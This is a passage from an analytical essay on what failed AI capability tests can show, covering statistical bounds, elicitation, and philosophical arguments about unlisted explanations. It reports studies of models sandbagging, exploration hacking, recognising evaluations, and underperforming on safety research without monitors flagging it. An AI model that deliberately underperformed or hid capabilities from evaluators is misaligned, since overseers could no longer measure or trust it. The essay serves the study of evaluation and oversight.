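Kaur treats the limit of what a benchmark can establish as a matter of calculation rather than judgement, but several inputs to the calculation are themselves judgements. The required likelihood ratio is 1/(L × prior odds), where L is how many times worse it is to deploy an unsafe model than to delay unnecessarily. A regulator who starts from even odds that the model is unsafe and sets L at 100 needs a ratio of 0.01, and so 9,204 clean prompts at a rate of 1 in 1,000. If the regulator instead starts from odds of ten to one that the model is unsafe, the required ratio is 0.001, which takes about half as many prompts again.

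The choice of the two rates matters as much. Each rate is what likelihoodists call a simple hypothesis, because it fixes the probability of every outcome. "The model is unsafe" is a composite hypothesis. It covers many possible rates, so its likelihood depends on how much weight each one gets. Suppose an unsafe model might have a rate of 0.01 or 0.001, and the acceptable one still has 0.0005. After 520 clean prompts, the likelihood ratio of unsafe to acceptable is 0.69 if 0.001 gets 90% of the weight, and 0.08 if 0.01 does. Two evaluators can therefore disagree about the likelihood ratio itself because they expect different rates from an unsafe model.

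Kaur also compares a clean run with a run that contains one harmful output. If the unsafe model produces harmful outputs at a rate of 1% and the acceptable model at 0.5%, the clean run carries 1.4 times as much evidence on a logarithmic scale. Both results favour the acceptable model, because the unsafe model would produce about five harmful outputs in 520 prompts. The comparison is therefore not a reason to trust a clean run over an observed failure. It also concerns only how often a harmful output occurs. One reproduced example is still far stronger evidence than a clean run about whether the model can produce that output at all.

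### Success rates and positive controls

A fixed list of prompts is a weak test because neither an unsafe model nor an acceptable one is likely to produce the harmful behaviour on any given prompt. A skilled tester who adapts to the model's answers may do far better. Kaur extends the formula to any procedure by replacing the two harm rates with the procedure's success rates at eliciting the harmful behaviour from an unsafe model and from an acceptable one.

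Suppose a red-team campaign succeeds against 90% of unsafe models and 10% of acceptable ones. If it fails, the likelihood ratio of unsafe to acceptable is 10%/90%, or 0.11. That is about as much evidence as roughly 4,400 clean prompts provide when the harm rate is 0.001 for unsafe models and 0.0005 for acceptable ones. If another procedure also succeeds against 90% of unsafe models but against 85% of acceptable ones, each failure gives a ratio of 10%/15%, or 0.67. Five such failures give 0.13, which is slightly weaker evidence than one failure of the first procedure. The figures are Kaur's illustrations and do not describe real procedures.

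Red-teamers usually report the attack success rate, which would be 90% for both procedures if they measured it on unsafe models. Calculating how much a failed attack should change the odds also requires the success rate on acceptable models. In a capability test, this second rate is the chance that a model without the dangerous capability passes anyway, and it could be high if the proxy tasks are much easier than the real activity. For example, a model might solve most beginner puzzles and still be useless for attacking a power company. If another model fails those puzzles, the result is evidence against the capability, but weaker evidence than if only dangerous models could solve them.

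Evaluators need a positive control, a model known to have the capability, to estimate how often a procedure finds the capability when it is there. They run the full procedure on that model and count how often the procedure finds the capability. Kaur writes that laboratories routinely build such models but almost never report the resulting detection rate, and that without this rate a null result "cannot be weighed at all".

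A few successful runs on a control cannot show that a test's miss rate is very low. If the procedure finds the capability in 20 runs out of 20, its miss rate could still be as high as 14% at 95% confidence. If models without the capability always fail, the likelihood ratio for one null result could be as weak as 0.14, and an evaluator who started at even odds could claim only that the chance the capability is present is at most about 12%. To get from even odds to 0.1% with that one null result, the evaluator would need a miss rate of about 0.1%, which would take around 3,000 control runs without a miss to show.

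The control also has to resemble the model under test. If that model recognises tests and behaves differently in them, a success rate measured on a cooperative control will be too high. The other rate, on acceptable models, is harder to measure because someone must first establish that a model is acceptable. Kaur suggests using an upper limit for it, which is cautious because it may understate the strength of the null result.

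### A limit that needs no prior odds

Testers can also get an absolute number directly from a clean run. If the true harm rate is p, the chance of no harmful output in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for p gives an upper limit of 1 − 0.05^(1/n), which is close to 3/n, the "rule of three". *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommends this rule to surgeons who have not yet seen a particular complication, provided they have more than 30 cases.

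Kaur calculates a 95% upper limit of 0.57%, or about one in 174, for 520 clean prompts. The limit is 0.14% for 2,100 clean prompts, and lowering it to 0.1% takes 2,995 clean trials. A developer would need about 30 million years of operation without such an event, or an equivalent amount of testing, to reach the 10⁻⁷ in Buhl and colleagues' example.

The 0.57% limit is absolute and doesn't depend on ranking hypotheses. Its 95% confidence level means that if a model's true rate were above 0.57%, fewer than 5% of runs of 520 prompts would be clean. It does not mean that this model's rate has a 95% probability of being below 0.57%, which would require prior probabilities for the possible rates. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns that different priors meant to be neutral can lead to conflicting conclusions. After 520 clean prompts, the expected rate is 0.19% if all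 rates were treated as equally probable beforehand, and half that under the Jeffreys prior, another standard choice.

A low success rate is also compatible with having the capability. Suppose a model finds a working exploit in one of every 1,000 attempts. Its success rate is well below 0.57%, but an attacker who makes 10,000 attempts should expect ten successes. Similarly, showing that fewer than 0.1% of test prompts produce harmful outputs would not show that the probability of a catastrophe is below Clymer and colleagues' 0.1% limit.

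The limit applies only to prompts like those in the test. Kaur points out that a harm could be confined to requests that almost never occur in the test but make up nearly all real use. A clean test run would then give no information about the rate in deployment unless the developer could justify an assumption linking the two. When Kaur compared two benchmarks with 9,089 real user queries, the benchmark prompts were more than three times as similar to one another as to the queries. Those queries came mostly from ordinary users, so the comparison doesn't show how much the benchmarks differ from real attacks.

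Safety cases often assume a link between failing a capability test and lacking the capability. In *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, Barnett and Thiergart (2024) identify a common premise that a model probably cannot cause harm with a capability it does not show in evaluations. According to Wu (2026), the field still has no clear theory of when a finite set of tests justifies a claim about a capability. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) describes current tests as "not yet sufficient to rule out a given harmful capability or behaviour".

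If a developer multiplies several upper limits to get the probability of a chain of events, the result is more pessimistic than the stated 5% suggests, as *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* explains. Comparing an upper limit with an observed rate can also mislead. A model with no harmful outputs in 30 trials has an upper limit of about 10%, whereas a model with ten in 1,000 has an observed rate of 1%. Someone who compares these two figures would prefer the model that has already produced harmful outputs, only because testers have run it more often.

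### Tests designed to show absence

Bukkapatnam and Karuturi build a formal test on the same mathematics in *When Can We Conclude a Dangerous Capability is Absent?* (listed for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning). Evaluators choose a threshold success rate in advance. They conclude that the model's true rate is below the threshold only if a model at the threshold would be unlikely to succeed as few times as the tested model did. The test is one-sided because it checks only for evidence that the true rate is below the threshold.

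With a threshold of 0.001 and a 5% error limit, the evaluators could draw this conclusion after 2,995 trials with no successes, or after roughly 4,700 with one success. They could not draw it after 520 trials, even with no successes, because a model exactly at the threshold has a 59.4% chance of that result. Even with 2,995 trials, the test may have low power, meaning a low chance of reaching the conclusion when it is true. A model with a true rate of 0.0005, half the threshold, has only a 22% chance of completing those trials without a success.

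Bukkapatnam and Karuturi propose a sequential version, in which evaluators recalculate the likelihood ratio after every trial and stop once it is decisive in either direction. When the capability is absent, this gives the same guarantees with up to 40% fewer trials on average. Testing many capabilities gives a developer more chances to clear a dangerous one by luck, so they also correct for the number tested. The simplest correction, Bonferroni's, divides the error limit by the number of capabilities. For ten capabilities and a threshold of 0.001, it raises the number of clean trials needed for each from 2,995 to 5,296.

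Bukkapatnam and Karuturi applied these methods to published data and found that several widely cited evaluations with negative findings had too little statistical power for the thresholds implied by their policy claims. Kaur found low power in a related task, telling two models apart. Across eight test suites, the chance of detecting a drop in the harm rate from 1% to 0.5% ranged from 15% to 59%, and reaching an 80% chance would take about 3,700 prompts per model. Putting an upper bound on a single model's harm rate is easier, and seven of the eight suites are large enough to do that at a rate of 1%.

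### When the trials are not independent

All these figures assume independent trials. Benchmark writers often produce many prompts from a few templates, and a model that refuses one version of a request will probably refuse the others. Statisticians adjust for this with the design effect, 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the average number of prompts per template and ρ is the correlation between answers to prompts from the same template. Dividing the total number of prompts by the design effect gives a rough effective sample size.

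If the 520 prompts come in families of 25 with a correlation of 0.1, the design effect is 3.4, so they provide about as much information as 153 independent prompts. Kaur treats this as an approximation and warns against putting the reduced number into the exact formula for an upper limit. Modeling the correlation directly gives a better answer. For 52 families of ten prompts with the same correlation, the standard statistical model (the beta-binomial) gives an AI with a harm rate of 0.001 a 69% chance of passing all 520 prompts, compared with 59% if the prompts were independent.

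Adaptive testing makes it even easier to overcount trials. An expert who sends a hundred prompts, choosing each in response to the last answer, has run one trial. A second trial would require starting again with a different tester or a fresh random seed. Published reports often leave the unit unclear. Anthropic's model card for Claude 2, which Kaur examines, reports that 4 of 328 prompts led to a response judged more harmful than a fixed refusal. That puts the rate per prompt between 0.33% and 3.09%. But the testers sampled five responses to each prompt and did not report how many of the 1,640 responses were harmful, so readers cannot calculate the rate per response, which is the rate users would encounter.

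Repeated trials help least when they can all miss the capability for the same reason. If a campaign misses the capability 10% of the time and never succeeds against a model without it, three independent campaigns that find nothing give a likelihood ratio of 0.001, which lowers a 50% probability to about 0.1%. But if there is a 2% chance, when the capability is present, that the tasks leave out the skill that matters and every campaign therefore misses it, the ratio can never fall below 0.02. The probability that the model has the capability then stays at about 2% or higher, however many campaigns the evaluators run.

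## Can evaluators tell a missing capability from a hidden or unelicited one?

A null result alone cannot show whether a capability is absent (H1), not elicited (H2) or hidden by sandbagging (H3), because all three hypotheses predict that the model will fail. But they predict different results when evaluators change their method. Better prompts, better tools or a little training should raise the score of a model that has the capability, unless the model also resists the change, but should do little for a model that lacks it.

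If evaluators can bring any model up to its best performance, a score that stays below the pass mark counts against both H2 and H3, so the developer doesn't have to work out which explanation is right. The strength of this evidence depends on how often the evaluators' methods succeed when there is a capability to find.

### An argument that elicitation bounds risk

*When does capability elicitation bound risk?*, a Redwood Research essay by Joshua Clymer, sets out what a developer would have to show. Clymer treats elicitation as a substitution, in which the developer measures stand-ins that are at least as dangerous as the people and the model it is worried about.

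For human misuse, evaluators can compare the red team's labour and skill with those of the people who might misuse the model. A red team of 100 full-time contractors probably has more people and more skill than the lone terrorists among them. This comparison holds only while the deployment stays the same, so the developer has to repeat the test as the public finds better ways to use the model.

The model is harder to replace, because it might do better in deployment than it did in the test. Clymer's argument against this possibility has three steps:

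1. **List the behaviours that could make the model underperform.** Besides sandbagging, Clymer names an aversion to harmful tasks and a habit of imitating people, which could hold a model back where other methods would suit it better.
2. **Show that training removes most of them.** Evaluators can test a "helpful-only" model, which the developer has trained to comply with every request. That training corrects a behaviour only if the behaviour appears during it. An aversion to harmful tasks probably will, as long as the training includes some harmful tasks.
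3. **Show that the rest are unlikely.** The main remaining worry is sandbagging confined to a few important tests, which helpful-only training may never touch.

Clymer suggests three kinds of evidence for the last step: the model cannot work out that underperforming would benefit it, its scores follow the trend of earlier models, and it does worse on hard problems than on easy ones, as models normally do. If this evidence is too weak, the developer can fine-tune the model on the dangerous task itself. The developer then has to argue that a model that sandbags on the test would also sandbag during this training, and that the training would remove the behaviour.

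### Where the steps can fail

The argument doesn't prove that the list is complete. Sandbagging is on the list, but training may still miss the tasks on which the model sandbags. Clymer imagines a developer with ten dangerous tasks who picks five at random for training and keeps the other five for testing. If the model sandbags on only one of the ten, there is a 50% chance that this task is in the test set and the model is never trained on it.

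Training also needs a signal that rewards the model for doing its best. People can only demonstrate or grade work they understand, so they may not notice a model holding back on a task it does better than they do. The model's best strategy may also be one that no person would demonstrate. In one test of research engineering, AI agents called the scoring function about eight times as often as the human participants, so a model trained to copy those people might score below its own best.

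Even with a good training signal, some underperformance can remain. If a model rarely sandbags, removing the behaviour barely improves its average result in training, so the training may not remove it. Reinforcement learning rewards a model for its own successful attempts, so there is nothing to reward if the model never makes a good one. Researchers call it "exploration hacking" when a model avoids good attempts on purpose.

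Clymer thought the models of the time were not capable enough for targeted sandbagging. That view is harder to defend in late 2026. Zvi Mowshowitz's *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks* quotes OpenAI's findings about its flagship model, Astra. On matched coding tasks, Astra completed about 16% of the hidden scoring items when OpenAI presented the work as capabilities research, and about 10% when OpenAI presented it as safety research. In most of the sessions where researchers first noticed the problem, the model's written reasoning contained no obvious decision to underperform, and OpenAI's monitors did not flag it.

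OpenAI's Marcus Williams says there is no evidence that the underperformance was strategic. He suggests that the model underperforms on tasks it judges dubious to avoid refusing openly. That would be closer to harm aversion than to scheming, but the motive doesn't matter to an inability argument, because a capability test with the same gap would understate the model's score by more than a third either way.

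### Models built to sandbag

Evaluators can measure how well their methods work on models deliberately trained to underperform, which serve as positive controls for H3. The usual technique is password-locking, which trains a model to do badly unless its input contains a password. The model's makers use the password to confirm that it still has the capability.

Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) tested this with two teams in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*. A red team prepared five models, two of which were sandbagging, and gave some of the models odd behaviors to mislead the blue team. The blue team had 160 person-hours to find the sandbaggers without training the models, then another 80 with training allowed. The table shows the probability of sandbagging that the blue team assigned to each model.

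| Model | Truth | Without training | With training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | Sandbags on many tasks | 25% | 96% |
| Oak | Sandbags on hacking puzzles only | 93% | 49% |
| Baobab | Harmless | 92% | 92% |
| Maple | Harmless | 91% | 49% |
| Yew | Harmless | 95% | 95% |

The blue team classified one model out of five correctly in the first round and two in the second. Its first-round ranking was also wrong, since the team put Cedar last and named Cedar as the only model it was confident should be deployed. The team found Yew suspicious because it expected a more capable model, but Yew was a small model that the team already had as a trusted reference, padded with layers that do nothing. The team's percentages are probably exaggerated, because it could win only by giving every sandbagger at least 90% and every harmless model at most 50%.

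Training was better at undoing sandbagging than at detecting it. Fine-tuning on a single correct demonstration of a task restored both sandbaggers to their full performance, although the blue team ran out of time to try this on Oak's puzzles, so that result comes from later analysis. The same method raised Baobab's score on a science test by 10 percentage points, so a rise does not prove that a model was sandbagging. This kind of false alarm does relatively little harm in an inability argument, because it makes the model look more dangerous. But training on one task did not reliably remove selective sandbagging on another, which is the failure in Clymer's example of ten tasks.

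Taylor and colleagues decline to give a detection rate because they had only one blue team and ten models, five of which came from a practice game. A method that detects two out of two sandbagging models could still miss up to 78% of such models, at 95% confidence. It may also be easier to restore the hidden capabilities of password-locked models than those of models that sandbag to pursue their own goals.

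Later experiments show that recovering a hidden capability depends heavily on the type of training. In *Exploration Hacking*, Jang, Falck and colleagues (2026) trained an open 14-billion-parameter model to write faulty code whenever a cue marked the task as a safety test. The model passed about 65% of test cases without the cue and about 20% with it. Reinforcement learning failed to restore the performance of the most thoroughly trained version, but supervised training on good solutions from a smaller model restored it within about 100 steps. In a similar biology experiment, the model's accuracy on marked questions fell during reinforcement learning, even though the training rewarded accuracy.

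A score that stays flat during reinforcement learning is weak evidence for H1, because exploration hacking can also keep a score flat. Automated monitors did distinguish exploration-hacking models from models that were simply weaker. Jang and colleagues call this encouraging but expected, since their models reasoned explicitly about underperforming.

In another experiment, Ryd and colleagues tested whether training could still restore a model's performance when the supervisors were weaker than the model. According to The Decoder's *Researchers may have found a way to stop AI models from intentionally playing dumb*, they trained an open model from OpenAI to give plausible wrong answers in mathematics, science and programming. Training it to imitate a weaker model's answers restored 85% to 94% of its performance, but only 40% in mathematics when the supervisor was very weak. Reinforcement learning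 alone almost always failed. Imitation followed by reinforcement learning restored 88% to 99%.

Those are good results for the evaluators, but the remaining gap matters near a threshold. If elicitation recovers 88% of a model's full score, a model that scores 44% could be capable of 50%. The developer would then need a safety margin of at least six percentage points, and would have to assume that a real sandbagging model responds to training as the artificial one did.

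Methods that look for signs of sandbagging, without trying to undo it, have done worse. One comes from neuropsychology, where clinicians use it to test whether a patient is faking a memory problem. Someone who knows none of the answers should get about 25 out of 100 four-choice questions right by guessing. The chance of getting 15 or fewer is about 1%, so a score that low suggests that the person knows the answers and is avoiding them. *Below-Chance Blindness* (2026) tried this test on small language models told to underperform. The models tended to favour particular answer positions instead of avoiding correct answers, which leaves little for the test to detect.

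Researchers also train probes, simple classifiers that look for signs of deception in a model's internal activity. In the auditing game, probes correctly pointed to Cedar, but other models' odd habits also triggered them. *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026) cites evidence that probes vary from model to model and generalise poorly across types of deception.

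### Models that recognise tests

The models in these experiments underperform because researchers trained them to. A model that sandbagged on its own initiative would first have to recognise that it was being tested. This ability, called evaluation awareness, is improving.

Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026), in *EvalDetectBench*, showed 12 models 746 transcripts, some from tests and some from real use, and asked which were which. Given one random transcript of each kind, the models would rate the test as more test-like between 76% and 89% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. In each of the three commercial model families, the newest model did best. These figures measure how well models can recognise tests when asked. They do not show how often models consider, without being asked, that they might be in a test, or whether they act on it. Li and colleagues also had to assume that the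 models answered honestly.

The evidence is mixed on whether a model's awareness of being tested changes its behaviour. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) reviews studies in which researchers altered this awareness. In some, safety-relevant behaviour changed, but the size and direction of the change varied between models. In another, adding or removing remarks about testing in open-weight models' reasoning had little or no effect on their answers.

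An OpenAI study from November 2026 suggests how awareness of being evaluated can lower a model's score without deliberate deception. Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) reports that Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen compared six models' behaviour on a test of respecting warnings with their behaviour in similar real coding sessions. The models mentioned being evaluated in 57% to 84% of test runs, against 5% to 23% of real sessions, and all six did worse in the test, by 10 to 37 percentage points. Models succeeded 61% of the time when they correctly guessed what the test measured, but 23% of the time when they mistook it for a test of resisting malicious instructions.

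This test measured behaviour rather than capability, and the researchers only roughly matched the tests to real sessions. Still, a model could misread a capability test in the same way, which would cause ordinary under-elicitation. Evaluation awareness can therefore raise the probability of H2 as well as H3.

Anthropic acknowledges in its 2026 risk report that its models may recognise tests more consistently than researchers believe, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) describes an outside organisation that declined to issue an assessment of a frontier model's alignment because the model mentioned being tested so often that the results were unreliable.

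### Can a test set an upper limit at all?

Barnett and Thiergart argue in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* that evaluations cannot establish upper bounds on capability, however thorough they are. Nobody has a principled way to tell whether elicitation has reached a model's maximum. Their main example is GPT-4 Turbo, which exploited 5% of one type of memory flaw in a cybersecurity benchmark. When other researchers gave the same model better scaffolding, the software that lets a model use tools and work in steps, it exploited 71% of the flaws with one attempt and 100% with several. If a score below 50% had counted as safe, the original test would have cleared the model by a wide margin.

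They see fine-tuning as only a partial remedy. Developers can train a model to reveal skills that people can demonstrate, such as exploiting known flaws, but they cannot write examples of attacks that no human has discovered. The sandbagging experiments do not resolve this objection, because in each one someone had correct answers or a password to check against.

Barnett and Thiergart make an exception, in principle, for misuse. A developer worried about human attackers needs to know only what those attackers could get out of the model, so the evaluators only have to be better at elicitation than the attackers. This closely matches Clymer's comparison of red teams with terrorists, and it fits the cyber example, where the attacker is a non-expert with $1,000. But Barnett and Thiergart think current evaluations do not meet this standard for elicitation. The exception would also stop applying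 if someone stole the model's weights, or if a better scaffold became public and the evaluators did not test again.

The exception does not apply to models that might act harmfully on their own, because such a model may be better at using its abilities than any evaluator is at eliciting them. In *Evaluating Frontier Models for Stealth and Situational Awareness*, Phuong, Zimmermann and colleagues nevertheless make an inability argument about scheming, in which a model covertly pursues a goal its developers do not share. They argue that a model would need basic awareness of its own situation and the stealth of a top human to cause severe harm this way. They built eleven tests of situational awareness and five of stealth, and they count the safety case as valid if a model passes fewer than 80% of the tests in either group.

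The best models passed three of the eleven awareness tests and two of the five stealth tests. Phuong and colleagues write that a model that fails these evaluations is "almost certainly incapable" of causing severe harm through scheming. This is an absolute claim, but no calculation connects the number of failed tests to a probability. The claim depends on a judgement that the tests are much easier than real scheming. The researchers call the exact thresholds "somewhat arbitrary", and two of the stealth tests have a human comparison group of only five people.

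They also took no measures against sandbagging. This is a particular problem here because a model would need some of the awareness and stealth that these tests measure in order to fail them on purpose. A model that cannot scheme would likely score low, but so would one that schemes well. The developer therefore needs separate evidence against H3 before the scores can support the claim.

The claim also covers only the tested models, such as Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and their immediate successors. Even within the tested group, scores differed widely. On one stealth test Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 18 out of 100 and Gemini 2.5 Deep Think scored 65, while the best human participants averaged 76. Later models are better at recognising their situation. In Li and colleagues' benchmark, the score for telling tests from real use rises from 76% for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 87% for Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview.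 Business Standard also reports that OpenAI's models tried to obtain information about their own cybersecurity evaluation during the 2026 incident at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Neither finding comes from the sixteen tests, but they make it unreasonable to extend "almost certainly incapable" to the models of late 2026 without retesting them.

### Three campaigns with a shared weakness

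Barnett and Thiergart's objection can be put in terms of probability. When three campaigns that each have a 10% chance of missing the capability all find nothing, the likelihood ratio is 0.001 if their misses are independent. It is at least 0.02 if there is a 2% chance that a single cause makes all three miss.

That cause need not be a gap in the tasks. The model might recognise each campaign as a test, or all three might use scaffolding that holds it back. The exact ratio is

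0.02 + 0.98 × 0.001 = 0.02098,

or about 0.021, which is 21 times the ratio for independent misses. Starting from even odds, the probability that the capability is present changes as follows:

| Campaigns that find nothing | If misses are independent | With a 2% chance of a common cause |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.1% | 10.6% |
| 2 | 0.99% | 2.9% |
| 3 | 0.10% | 2.1% |
| 10 | Less than one in a billion | 2.0% |

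The third campaign lowers the probability by less than one percentage point, and the next seven hardly change it. To lower it further, the evaluators need a method that the common cause would not defeat. In the auditing game, reading transcripts and trying new prompts both failed on Cedar, while fine-tuning succeeded, so adding more prompts would have been a poor use of the blue team's time.

For sandbagging, the 2% is the probability that a model with the capability sandbags, multiplied by the probability that a sandbagging model defeats every campaign. These could be 10% and 20%, for example. In Clymer's argument, evidence that sandbagging is unlikely lowers the first probability, and training that removes sandbagging lowers the second.

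However many campaigns a developer runs, if it starts from even odds and wants to claim 0.1%, the chance of sandbagging multiplied by the chance that a sandbagging model defeats every campaign must be below 0.1%. If the chance of sandbagging is 10%, the second chance must be below 1%. To show this at 95% confidence, the developer would have to test 299 sandbagging control models without missing one, and all of them would have to be good substitutes for a model that sandbags spontaneously. Taylor and colleagues' final game had two sandbagging models, both built from the same original model.

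## What if the true explanation is not on the list?

The evaluators could put a 2% chance on a common cause of failure only because they had thought of one. A capable model might also fail a test for a reason nobody has thought of. In *Laws and Symmetry* (1989), the philosopher Bas van Fraassen raised this problem for reasoning from explanations in general, and philosophers still disagree about how to answer it.

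### The best of a bad lot

Van Fraassen was attacking inference to the best explanation, the rule of believing whichever hypothesis best explains the evidence. People can only compare explanations that someone has proposed. If all of these are false, even someone who compares them perfectly will pick a false one, the best of a bad lot.

Dellsén's *Reactionary Responses to the Bad Lot Objection* adapts an example from van Fraassen. Someone hears scratching in the wall and the patter of little feet, and their cheese disappears. They consider three explanations: an elaborate prank, hallucinations combined with memory loss, and cheese that has come to life. The prank is the best of the three but still very improbable, because they haven't thought of a more likely explanation, a mouse.

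Knowing the best available option is enough for some purposes. But Lipton (1993) points out in *Is the Best Good Enough?* that a doctor considering a drug with serious side effects needs to know how likely it is to work, not just that it is likelier to work than any other drug. A developer deciding whether to release a model is in the same position.

Stathis Psillos, a defender of the rule, challenged van Fraassen to show that the truth is more likely to lie outside the list than on it. Ladyman, Douven and colleagues (1997) reply in *A Defence of van Fraassen's Critique of Abductive Inference* that van Fraassen doesn't have to show this, because anyone who relies on the rule must give a reason to think that the truth is on the list. Safety cases likewise place the burden of proof on the developer.

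### Can someone rank well without any absolute knowledge?

Lipton restates the objection as two premises. The first is that scientists can reliably rank the theories they have thought of, but cannot tell how probable the top one is. The second is that they have no reason to think those theories include the true one. He has two replies.

His first argument is that scientists don't need a full list of rivals, because a theory and its negation cover every possibility. A scientist who can reliably rank that pair knows which of them is true. Dellsén objects that a negation usually explains nothing. If a lock is broken and valuables are missing, "there was a burglary" explains the scene and "there was no burglary" does not, so the burglary hypothesis would rank higher however weak the evidence for it was.

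The same happens when a model fails a capability test. The hypothesis that the model lacks the capability explains the failure by itself, while the hypothesis that it has the capability needs an added reason why the test missed it. An evaluator who compared the two only as explanations would prefer the first after any failure, even if the test was very poor.

Lipton also counts "this theory has a probability above one half" and its negation as a pair that scientists can rank. By the same logic, evaluators could rank "the probability of the capability is below 0.1%" against its negation, and a reliable ranking would give the developer its bound. But evaluators would need the absolute knowledge that the developer was missing to rank that pair reliably.

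Lipton's second reply is that the objection contradicts itself. It has three steps:

1. Scientists rank theories reliably, as the objection grants.
2. They rank new theories with the help of background theories, so their rankings can be reliable only if most of that background is at least roughly true.
3. The background consists of winners of earlier rankings, so scientists must often have had a roughly true theory on their list.

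To support the second step, Lipton imagines two communities that are equally good at ranking. One was lucky and thought of true theories in the past, while the other thought only of badly wrong ones. The two communities would not be equally reliable at ranking new theories today.

Dellsén answers that the first two steps use "reliable" in different senses. Scientists may well be reliable at ranking theories by how well the available evidence supports them, but they could do this with false background theories because evidence can be misleading. Reliably ranking theories by how close they are to the truth does require true background theories, but scientists are not reliable enough at this for the first step to hold. Until the 1950s or 1960s, for example, the evidence arguably favoured fixed continents over continental drift. Dellsén adds that an opponent could reject the third step, since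 scientists may not have reached their background theories by picking the best explanation.

I think Dellsén's answer succeeds, but a developer would gain little even if it failed. Lipton concludes only that reliable rankers must regularly think of roughly true theories, and he accepts that in particular cases they do not. A safety case concerns one particular case, and thinking of roughly true theories regularly is far from doing so 99.9% of the time.

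### Is the rule at fault, or the list?

Jonah Schupbach replied in 2014 that van Fraassen blames inference to the best explanation for a fault in its inputs. A valid deduction can lead to a false conclusion if its premises are false, and the rule likewise needs a good list of candidate explanations.

Dellsén answers that the items on the list are not premises. In the mouse example, both premises are true because the cheese did disappear and a prank is the best of the three explanations considered. The conclusion is still improbable, which cannot happen in a valid deduction from true premises. Dellsén also considers judging the rule only on the assumption that the list contains the truth. By that standard, it would be acceptable to trust a source's latest hypothesis on the grounds that all its earlier ones had proved false.

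A safety case has this form if it concludes that H1 (absent) is true by ruling out H2 (not elicited), H3 (sandbagging) and H4 (not captured). The developer needs evidence that the list is complete, whether an incomplete list is a fault of the rule or of the input.

Other philosophers change the rule. Alan Musgrave proposed in 1988 that the best explanation must also be good enough, but Dellsén notes that nobody has worked out what "good enough" means. Davey (2024), in *There Are No Bad Lots, Only Bad Formulations*, would allow the inference only to people who have justified beliefs about all the easily available explanations, a condition usually met only late in an inquiry. Iranzo (2001), in *Bad Lots, Good Explanations*, argues that justification for believing an explanation doesn't come from comparing it with rivals at all. Dellsén prefers to treat the best explanation as a working hypothesis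 that guides further research. On that view, a ranking with H1 first could help evaluators choose their next test, but it would not justify releasing the model.

### A list that is complete by definition

The objection does not apply to the list "present, absent", because one of the two must be true. Evaluators can also make the list of four explanations complete by defining H2 broadly enough. A model that has the capability but fails the test either cannot do the test tasks (H4), can do them but held back on purpose (H3), or can do them but failed for any other reason (H2).

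But the stretched H2 includes causes that nobody has thought of, and evidence against the familiar causes may not count against those. Suppose the scoring software rejects correct answers in an unusual format. Fine-tuning would not raise the model's score, and the evaluators would wrongly take this as evidence against H2. They can check for a fault like this only once someone has thought of it.

The problem returns in the likelihood ratio because the chance that a capable model fails the test includes the chance that it fails for reasons the evaluators have not considered. Goemans and colleagues' cyber template in effect sets this second chance to zero.

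### The catch-all hypothesis

Statisticians and philosophers represent unlisted explanations with a catch-all hypothesis, which holds that none of the listed explanations is true. The philosopher Abner Shimony discussed it in 1970 as a way to keep an open mind and suggested giving it no numerical prior probability.

The catch-all's likelihood is just as hard to state. A specific hypothesis, such as "each dish has a 20% chance of being infected", gives a definite probability to each possible result. The catch-all covers every other hypothesis, including some that make the evidence certain and some that make it impossible, so its likelihood is an average over them, and nobody knows how much weight each should get.

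In *New Theory about Old Evidence*, Wenmackers and Romeijn (2016) build a method called open-minded Bayesianism around these two unknowns. In their example, a food inspector assumes that each dish has a 1% chance of infection in a clean kitchen and a 20% chance in an unclean one. She tests five dishes, and all are positive. The probability of this result is 10⁻¹⁰ for a clean kitchen and 0.00032 for an unclean one. If she started from even odds and considered only these two hypotheses, she would now be more than 99.9999% sure that the kitchen is unclean.

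She then realises that her test strips may be contaminated, which would make every dish test positive. If she gives the three hypotheses equal prior probabilities, contaminated strips become 3,125 times as probable as an unclean kitchen, whose probability falls to about 0.03%. The evidence has not changed, and an unclean kitchen is still 3.2 million times as probable as a clean one.

The inspector had reason to suspect that an explanation was missing, because five positives were very improbable under both of her original hypotheses. A failed capability test gives evaluators no such reason, because H1 predicts the failure perfectly.

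In Wenmackers and Romeijn's method, the probability of a listed hypothesis after the evidence is

a / (a + b + τx),

where a is its prior probability times its likelihood, b is the sum of the same products for the other listed hypotheses, τ is the prior probability of the catch-all and x is its likelihood. Because τ and x are unknown, so is the result. The ratio between two listed hypotheses is still known, because both have the same denominator and it cancels out.

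In the earlier example, the evaluators gave 50% to H1, 45% to "present and the test will reveal it", 2% each to H2 and H4, and 1% to H3. Now let w be the probability, before the test, that the model has the capability and the test will miss it for an unlisted reason. This is the τx of the formula. If w comes out of the 45%, the failed test leads to these probabilities:

| w | H1, absent | H2, not elicited | Capability present |
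|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90.9% | 3.6% | 9.1% |
| 0.5% | 90.1% | 3.6% | 9.9% |
| 5% | 83.3% | 3.3% | 16.7% |
| 20% | 66.7% | 2.7% | 33.3% |
| 45% | 50% | 2.0% | 50% |

H1 is 25 times as probable as H2 in every row, but the probability that the capability is present ranges from 9.1% to 50%. Even if the evaluators ruled out H2, H3 and H4 completely, they would have to show that w is below about 0.05% to claim a 0.1% bound.

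A ranking alone allows an even wider range of probabilities. If evaluators rank H1 to H4 but not the catch-all, the catch-all can have any probability up to 1, and so can the presence of the capability. This is true even if they judge H1 to be 3,000 times as probable as each of its three named rivals. Ranking the catch-all last would lower the upper bound on the capability's probability to 4/5. To lower it to 0.1%, they would have to judge H1 about 4,000 times as probable as each of its four rivals, including the catch-all, which they cannot describe.

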